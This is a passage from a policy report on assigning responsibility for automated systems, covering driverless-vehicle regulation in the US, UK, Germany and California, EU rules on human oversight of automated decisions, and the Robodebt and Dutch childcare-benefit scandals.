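The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) had the easiest task, because it only had to pass on information and encouragement. The NTSB closed its recommendation to the association on 15 December 2020, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. AAMVA's advice to states now includes a chapter on test permits, but its *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the advice as voluntary and the association as neutral on whether states should regulate at all. Closing the recommendation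 therefore does not show that any state changed its rules.

The NTSB gave Uber its highest rating, "Exceeds Recommended Action", which means that the recipient of a recommendation did more than the board envisioned. Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, told Aurora (2021), a developer of driverless lorries that had bought Uber's self-driving division, that Uber had set up a safety management system and promoted the idea to the rest of the industry. He said that only five other highway recommendations had earned the rating since 2010. The interview was published in June 2021 and describes the recommendation's closure as recent, but the NTSB's website dates it to April 2024. The board must have made the decision by June 2021, unless it later reopened the matter.

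All the open recommendations would have required a public body to review a company's plan before its first test drive. The closed recommendations asked a company to make internal improvements and an association to write to its members.

The board made a related request in 2020, asking NHTSA to check how well companies' self-assessments dealt with school buses, and it still rates NHTSA's response as unacceptable. A written plan might not have prevented Waymo's 2025 violations, since a later software update caused many of them, but it would have given NHTSA a commitment to hold the company to.

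### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a self-assessment, it lets a reader find the step where the argument fails. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should address. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The company chooses its claims but must support them and have an independent assessor examine the safety case. The standard does not set a pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate.

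An invented example can show how one part of such a case might work. A robotaxi company makes the claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. It supports the claim with three arguments:

| Argument | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a school bus and its signals | Records of 30,000 encounters, checked against cameras on the buses | A bus the car did not recognise |
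| The car stays stopped even if it is in the bus's way | Closed-course and simulator tests of every new software version | A car that drives on to make room |
| One wrong answer from a remote assistant cannot release the car | Tests in which assistants deliberately give wrong answers | A car that moves after a single wrong "no" |

If the true rate were exactly one violation in 10,000 encounters, the chance of seeing none in 30,000 would be 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5 per cent. A clean record of that length therefore supports the claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 with roughly 95 per cent confidence. At 2,000 encounters a week, the company would need 15 weeks to collect it. If one violation occurred, the company would need about 47,000 encounters in total for the same confidence.

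The calculation assumes that the software and the conditions stay the same. Waymo's faulty update in 2025 would have made records from the older version poor evidence about the new one, and the second argument is meant to catch that kind of fault. The third would have exposed the weakness behind the January 2026 incident in Austin. But the right arguments are easy to choose in hindsight, and a safety case written in early 2025 might have included neither of these.

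Evidence can also be sound but come from the wrong system. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX 8. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues also warn that organisations can end up following safety procedures for their own sake. A company that writes its safety case after deciding to launch is likely to do this, because it will look for evidence that supports the decision.

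Some developers publish part of their reasoning about safety. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) follows the five top-level claims of the company's safety case, which include that its lorries drive proficiently and fail safely. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes how the company builds its safety case. Both are more informative than marketing material, but outsiders cannot check the evidence from a summary. An independent auditor can check it without exposing trade secrets, provided that the auditor sees the test data, including the failures, and publishes the conclusions.

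### New rules in 2026

NHTSA has begun work on the kind of evaluation it considered premature in 2020. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is drafting requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. On 30 July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project with an SAE affiliate to gather data for the first national performance standards.

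On the same day, NHTSA allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company, to deploy vehicles that do not meet some federal standards written for cars with drivers. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) puts the limit at 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that NHTSA attached a condition that lets it issue operating authorisations and update them as the technology matures. This is closer to approving a service in advance than anything NHTSA did after Tempe, but it applies only to Zoox, and a company that fits its software to an ordinary car, as Uber did, does not need an exemption.

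Other changes would remove requirements. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles. In October, the agency also proposed easing some lighting rules. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) adds that special lamps to identify automated vehicles would remain optional. These proposals have little bearing on the failures in Tempe or San Francisco, because a brake pedal is useful only if someone is there to press it.

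In July the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to make safety management systems compulsory and to set up national data sharing. Making the systems compulsory would apply what the NTSB asked of Uber to the whole industry. In the same letter, Duffy proposed a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. This could spare companies from satisfying 50 sets of rules. But the NTSB has credited some states with acting where federal rules were missing, and the programme could displace those states' stricter requirements before a federal replacement is ready.

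California has closed part of the gap in crash reporting. Since 1 July 2026, a law known as AB 1777 has allowed police to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV, so the state can now build a record of violations that hurt nobody, although only those for which an officer issues a notice.

### Four tests of a review

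A review is more useful if the reviewers are independent of the company, can get the data they need, publish what they find, and check afterwards that the remedy worked. No part of the American system meets all four conditions.

| | Independence | Access to data | Publication | Check on the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's crash report | None | Complete, but the company selects what to send | Monthly, with up to three items withheld | None |
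| NTSB investigation | Strong, though it relies on company experts for some facts | Strong, with power to subpoena | Full report and docket | Records whether recipients act, not whether roads become safer |
| NHTSA defect investigation | Strong | Strong, with penalties for not answering | Partial | Possible through a recall query |
| Review by a firm the company hires, as at Cruise | Weak | Wide inside the company, limited outside it | The company's choice, unless a regulator orders it | None built in |
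| Safety case | Depends on the assessor | Depends on what the company shows the assessor | Usually a summary | Continuous, if the company keeps the case up to date |

The NTSB does best on independence and publication, partly because it has no power to regulate. An agency that had approved Uber's tests would have been investigating its own decision, whereas the NTSB could criticise Arizona and NHTSA freely. Its lack of regulatory power also meant that both could ignore its criticism.

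The weakest part of the system is checking whether a recall fixed the problem. NHTSA has opened such checks in the two cases where they mattered most, Autopilot's driver monitoring and Waymo's behaviour around school buses, but each began with a count of new incidents and no agreed measure of success. NHTSA could ask companies to propose a measure when they file a recall. For example, Waymo could have stated how many violations per 10,000 stopped school buses it expected after the update, then reported the actual number each month.

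## Laws that name the responsible party in advance

Prosecutors decided who should be held responsible for the Tempe crash after it happened, and a jury did the same for the crash in Key Largo. Britain, Germany and California have since passed laws that assign responsibility before a driverless vehicle goes into service, though each chose a different party. The European Union's general rules on automated decisions rely heavily on the person who checks the decisions.

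### Britain's self-driving entity, operator and user

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. A Tesla on Autopilot does not qualify because its driver has to watch the road, so the driver gets none of the protection described below.

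Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The company must be of good repute and financially sound, and a public register will list its name. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed no-user-in-charge operator must oversee the journey. The operator, which may be the same company, is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Running a driverless vehicle without a licensed operator is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

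Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* gives the example of a delivery van with mud on a sensor. Presumably the self-driving entity would answer for software that failed to notice the blocked sensor, and the operator would answer for staff who sent the van out dirty. If they are separate companies, each might blame the other. The Act partly settles such disputes, because the self-driving entity escapes sanctions for a traffic violation only if the operator's breach of duty was the sole cause.

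The "user-in-charge" is a person who could take the controls but is letting the system drive. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. In other respects she is legally the driver, so she needs a licence and must be sober. Her immunity does not cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car parked illegally. She also loses it if she tampers with the equipment to make the system work where it is not authorised.

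The immunity can also end with a "transition demand", the Act's term for a takeover request. The user must be able to perceive the request and have enough time to prepare and take control. Until that time runs out, the car must keep driving safely and legally. It must then alert her again and, if she still has not responded, deal safely with the situation.

### A takeover request that nobody answers

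Suppose a car is authorised to drive itself on motorways except in heavy rain. Its user is dozing at 70 mph (113 km/h) when a storm begins, and the car gives her ten seconds to take over (an invented figure, since the Act specifies none). She does not respond. The car travels 313 metres in those ten seconds, sounds its second alert and should then come to a safe stop. The legal consequences of a crash depend on when it happens and what the car was doing.

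| Time and cause of the crash | The user | The self-driving entity |
|---|---|---|
| During the ten seconds | Immune from driving offences | Faces sanctions if the car broke a traffic law |
| After the ten seconds, while the car is stopping as its authorisation requires | No longer immune | Faces sanctions if the car broke a traffic law |
| After the ten seconds, because the car drove on at full speed in breach of its authorisation | Immune | Faces sanctions |

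If the user loses her immunity, prosecutors would still have to prove an offence, and they could not treat something the car did by itself as her doing. To claim immunity, she must prove that the system was driving and that her time to take over had not run out. If it had run out and she blames the car for failing to stop safely, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt. Much of the evidence will be in the company's data. The Act lets ministers require companies to share data with public authorities and insurers, but the user will also need access to defend herself.

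A user-in-charge is better placed than Vasquez was in Tempe, where the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. However, the user-in-charge must respond after a period when the law allowed them to stop watching the road. Whether ten seconds, or any other period, is fair depends on how quickly people who haven't been watching the road can understand the traffic around them. The government should test this before authorising a car.

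An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to compensate people injured by an automated vehicle that was driving itself (Singh and Singh, 2025, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*). An injured person would therefore not have to wait for the outcome of a prosecution.

The government can order the self-driving entity to prevent similar violations, make amends to other road users or pay a penalty, and it can suspend the vehicle's authorisation. It only has to prove that the car did something that would have been an offence if a human had been driving, not that anyone was careless. This goes some way towards the legislation Matthias wanted for harm that is nobody's fault. But these sanctions are civil, and if the software kills someone by driving badly, the Act does not make the company guilty of the driving offence from which it protects the user.

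### Offences for misleading safety information

The Act's criminal penalties for companies mainly concern what they tell the government. A company commits an offence if it gives false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it has a duty to provide. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent, but the company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence rises from five years to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

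Ministers can require each company to nominate an individual responsible for its safety information. If the company commits one of the basic information offences, this person is also guilty unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consented to or connived in the offence is guilty as well.

These rules address the failure at Cruise, where nobody had the job of making sure that regulators got the facts. They also resemble Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance. Their weakness is that the Act itself requires the nominated person to consent to the role but not to be senior. If a company nominated someone like the paralegal who drafted Cruise's crash report, that person could be blamed but would have little power to obtain the facts. The government could prevent this by requiring companies to nominate a director.

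Companies cannot yet use this system. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* says full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The government expects to consult on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

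A ban on misleading marketing will start sooner. Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026) reports that from 7 January 2027, sellers may not use words such as "self-driving" or "autonomous" for a vehicle that has not been authorised. The ban appears to cover the name "Full Self-Driving", but the list of restricted words does not include "Autopilot", the name NHTSA objected to.

### Germany's technical supervisor

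Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The rules, which are in force, give duties to the manufacturer, the vehicle's owner and a "technical supervisor", who must be human. The owner must make sure that someone does this job.

The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough and it would not endanger anyone. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving at any time.

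This role is close to that of Waymo's remote assistant in Austin, but it carries a legal duty at the point where the assistant made a mistake. A German supervisor who could not see a bus's signals clearly would have to refuse permission to pass it. Supervisors also have time to decide, because the vehicle waits for them.

The owner is liable for damage up to a limit, even when not at fault, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. This protects the supervisor from much of the financial cost, but not from prosecution for negligence. Germany has put an individual in the position that Elish worries about, though the supervisor can refuse when the vehicle sends poor data. Britain's Act gives the equivalent responsibility to the licensed operator, which is easier to hold to account for understaffing or bad training.

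### California's notices to manufacturers

California holds the manufacturer responsible, meaning the company with the permit. Since July 2026, police have addressed notices of noncompliance to that company because there is no driver to ticket. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then leave it with the registration papers in the car or hand it to a company representative at the scene. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked the driving as potentially dangerous.

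The notice is weaker than an ordinary traffic ticket, although the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes police as able to "cite" companies for moving violations. The DMV's instructions attach no fine to the notice and put the company's permit at risk only if the company fails to forward it. Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it. Before the law took effect, the trade publication Land Line reported critics' complaints that it did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice.

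The DMV's power over permits is a much stronger sanction. Under regulations it adopted in April 2026, it can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's corrections after similar incidents in May had not been enough. This time it must show the DMV that its corrections work before resuming driverless freeway trips. With the school-bus recall, by contrast, Waymo kept driving while regulators counted new violations.

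California has also legislated on the dispute over where remote staff work. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that a law signed on 30 September will regulate the location and licensing of remote drivers from 1 July 2028.

### When a score is the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers many kinds of automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

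Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have a reason to add a person who approves whatever the software recommends. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities warned that an organisation could not avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

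The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related way of avoiding the article in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. It gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor, claiming it was a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that only the lenders made decisions.

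The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, an applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

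The ruling prevents a developer from escaping Article 22 just because another organisation sends the refusal letter. It does not specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender that follows 99 per cent of low scores probably does, but one that follows 70 per cent after examining each applicant's records is harder to classify.

### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

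The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets out what a human overseer needs. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or determine who receives public benefits. Most of these provisions don't apply to cars because separate EU rules govern vehicle approval.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the design must allow them to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

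Article 26 applies to deployers, such as a bank that uses a credit-scoring system. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

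The high-risk duties in these two articles do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives both dates.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested to him that people cannot do what the policies ask.

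Ben Green argues that ineffective human oversight makes governments more willing to adopt a flawed system, because officials can defend the system by pointing to the human who has the final say. If the system then causes harm, its vendor and the agency using it can blame that person. *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, shows how a human's final say can help justify using a system. The court allowed judges to consider a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, partly because the judge would still make the decision, although the defendant could not find out how the company that produced the score calculated it.

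Ben Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

The AI Act's defenders can reply that it requires more than a human's signature. An employee who lacks training, or the power to reject the system's advice, would not satisfy Article 26. The Act also places duties on both the developer and the deployer, so neither can simply blame the employee.

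This answers part of the objection. Oversight requires competence and authority, but a person with both may still miss errors. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Ben Green's argument still applies if regulators accept a training certificate and a job description as proof of effective oversight.

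His argument is weaker for decisions that people contest. An applicant who challenges a refusal under Article 22 may submit a payslip that the system never processed. This gives the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the recommendation and independent evidence to check it against, both of which someone approving hundreds of routine cases usually lacks. But it helps only people who know they can object and have the time to do so.

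### Proof that oversight works

The number of times a deployer's staff overrule its system can be misleading evidence of whether they exercise real judgement. In an invented example, a bank's software recommends refusing 1,000 loans and is wrong about 100 of them. Two loan officers each review all 1,000 cases.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overruled | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 30 | 50 |
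| Correct refusals overturned | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 100 | 60 |

The two officers overrule the software equally often. Officer A does not change the bank's total number of wrong decisions, while Officer B reduces it by 40 per cent.

To compare the officers, the bank needs cases with known answers. It could take old applications that a panel has examined in full, attach wrong recommendations to some, and mix them into the officers' ordinary work. This is much safer than planting failures in a car, because no real applicant would be at risk. If an officer caught 50 of 100 planted errors, the bank could be fairly confident that she catches between 40 and 60 per cent of such errors. It would also need to include correct recommendations, to find out how often she overturns those.

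The test should use the officers' normal workload. An officer who must clear 40 cases an hour has 90 seconds for each. She may have the authority to reject a recommendation but no time to find a reason to. An outside auditor should also check whether officers who often disagree with the software receive worse appraisals. If officers catch few errors even with more time and better records, the bank should stop counting their review as a safeguard.

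Article 14 does not require overseers to catch a minimum share of errors. Unless regulators or technical standards add such a requirement before December 2027, a bank could document its officers' training and authority without ever measuring whether the officers improve its decisions.

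## Robodebt and the removal of human review

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a welfare-debt scheme designed so that most cases would go from a computer match to a demand for money without any official looking at them. The software had bugs, but the main fault was that officials gave it an unlawful rule, which it applied as they intended.

The scheme had several official names, but Australians call it Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal power to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface and overview of the commission's report.

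### How averaging created a debt

The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. Recipients declared their earnings every fortnight, and by law their benefit depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. Employers separately reported each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one total for the year.

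Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years, a practice known as data matching. Each year the department picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies that probably meant an overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from a discrepancy without those records. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the software used income averaging, which divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period.

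Suppose a woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, correctly declaring no earnings. Her employer reports A$16,900 for the year, which the software averages to A$650 a fortnight. Under benefit rules invented for this example, she receives A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150.

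| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$650 | A$650 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None | A$300 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$250 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$3,250. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, which makes A$3,575. She owes nothing.

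If her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread the A$16,900 over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, and exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were also at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He warned about averaging in 2017, but thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

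### The recipient as supervisor

Under Robodebt, people accused of owing money had to find out what they had earned and when, which had been the compliance officer's main task. Few could do it. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. Some employers had closed, and some former recipients had moved and never saw the letter.

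People who did reply could make things worse. The woman in the example could truthfully confirm that she had earned A$16,900 that year, with no warning on the screen that the software would average it. The debt notice would not explain the calculation either. To save money, the department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters and told officers to send people online.

Officials defended averaging as the best available evidence and said they used it only when someone had failed to provide anything better. An agency can reasonably ask people to explain a discrepancy, and some recipients had been paid too much. But a person's failure to reply doesn't show when she earned her wages. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would average the income of most of the others. From September 2016 it sent 20,000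 letters a week, equal to the number of cases its officers had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

Recipients could still ask for a review, but reviewers had little information with which to check the debts. Luke Baker, who reviewed decisions between 2014 and 2017, told the royal commission that Robodebt files lacked the debt team's usual explanation and that staff had no training in reviewing averaged debts (InDaily, *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission*, 2023). In January 2017, a whistleblower said that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

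Human Services later had to bring in many temporary staff because the online system worked so badly, but the averaging continued. Before Robodebt, an officer's duty to obtain the pay records had protected people, and putting more staff back into the process did not restore that duty.

### What officials knew

Lawyers at Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser there wrote that it could produce the wrong debt. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received advice in a brief that the scheme would need new legislation. He agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal, including the legal changes.

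Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. It still included 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had barely changed, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The royal commission therefore found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed. A law permitting averaging would have had to change people's entitlements years after they had received the money, and Parliament might well have refused to pass it.

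By January 2017 newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, had begun an inquiry. Social Services got a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no statute or case. The department sent the Ombudsman this opinion and held back the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave it to him but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns.

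The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law and that the debts it raised were accurate given the information available. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Officials had deceived him, but he had the 2014 advice when he reported and chose not to raise the legal question.

Further warnings followed:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
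| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice states that averaging tax office data is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advise that averaging cannot prove the debt of Madeleine Masterton, who has gone to court | Human Services recalculates her debt as nil and seeks the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | The government settles a second case, Deanna Amato's, and stops relying on averaging alone in November |

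Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had already set aside some debts for the same reason. Human Services disagreed with those rulings, so under its own arrangements it should have referred them to Social Services to consider an appeal. Instead it corrected those debts and continued averaging other recipients' income. An appeal might have produced a more authoritative ruling against the whole scheme. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients could not learn that the argument they needed had already succeeded.

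### Staff who objected

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 about debts calculated from averaged income, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She told her department that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", as quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. She retired in July 2017, while the scheme was still running.

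Karen Harfield, who ran customer compliance at Human Services, told the royal commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget required a high number of reviews (*Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, The New Daily, 2022). Another witness described an office spreadsheet that ranked compliance officers. The royal commission found that leaders judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. By those measures, a wrong debt counted as a success, at least until somebody overturned it, and staff who stopped to question a debt were holding up the work.

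Some employees gave up challenging decisions. One former employee wrote in an anonymous account published by Riotact (2023), "I stopped questioning decisions that I knew were wrong." While still in the job, she no longer provided a check on the software.

### Refunds and settlements

The Federal Court declared by consent in the Amato case that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government announced refunds in 2020, while facing a class action that the Solicitor-General said it would lose. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It had expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, of which Robodebt was the largest part.

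The government settled the class action in November 2020, and The New Daily (2024) puts the settlement at A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation. Much of that sum was money the government had no legal basis to demand. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation after the claimants used the royal commission's evidence to reopen the case.

Estimates of the number of people affected differ. Jones's *Fearful and forceless* gives 433,000 people with averaged debts, while the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. The figure of 381,000 is lower because it covers only people who received refunds.

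### The outcome for named officials

The public service commissioner examined the conduct of 16 public servants and published findings in 2024. According to AAP, the inquiry found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until 2017, had failed to seek legal advice or respond to whistleblowers, and that her successor, Renée Leon, had not properly briefed the Solicitor-General. SBS reports that the inquiry concluded no one person was wholly to blame and described a chain of individual failures. This is the problem of many hands, but the inquiry named the two most senior officials and specified what each had done.

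The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The anti-corruption commission announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate. It argued, in a statement quoted in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a penalty. An independent inspector then found that the anti-corruption commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the decision, and an investigation began in April 2025.

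The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people investigated. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigation cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. This is compatible with the earlier findings against Campbell, because an official can fail badly in her duties without acting corruptly.

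Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted based on this investigation. The commission judged that the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions made to its investigators. The admissions also undermine the commission's original reason for not investigating. The commission was right that the departments had few new documents to offer, but questioning people produced evidence it had not expected.

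All the hearings were private because the commission worried that public ones could prejudice a trial. That was reasonable while a trial was possible, but there was no trial, and the public did not hear the testimony. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the decision, noting that an anti-corruption body in New South Wales has held public hearings without preventing later convictions. Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. She called the outcome "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

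### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in their childcare-benefit claims, and many had to repay ruinous sums. It used a model that gave each application a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for checking. An official therefore reviewed these cases, unlike most of those in Robodebt, but did not know why the model had selected them. The authority also applied the benefit rules so strictly that a parent could lose a whole year's benefit over a small gap in the paperwork. A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in December 2020. Mark Rutte's government took collective responsibility and resigned the following month, whereas no Australian government resigned over Robodebt. However, Rutte won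 the next election and remained prime minister.

### Why a debt scheme is harder to stop than a car

Robodebt's harm was harder to notice than a fatal crash, which happens at a known time and place and brings the police. The harm was spread over four years and hundreds of thousands of households, each of which saw one confusing letter. Tribunal members saw one case at a time. Only the departments had the totals, and they treated even the worst outcomes as separate events. The royal commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving debts, and found that none of these deaths had led either department to review the whole scheme.

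Vasquez had a few seconds to prevent the crash in Tempe, whereas the officials in charge of Robodebt had nearly three years between the public outcry of January 2017 and the end of averaging. They paused the online system that January, which showed that they could stop. Bainbridge would have considered this a process that people could safely supervise, since they had ample time to work out what was wrong, but she was writing about operators who wanted to find the fault.

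Robodebt's victims also had to investigate its errors themselves. The NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash from Uber's logs, but Robodebt recipients had to reconstruct their own earnings from old payslips to challenge a calculation nobody had shown them. Most had no reason to suspect that the arithmetic itself was wrong.

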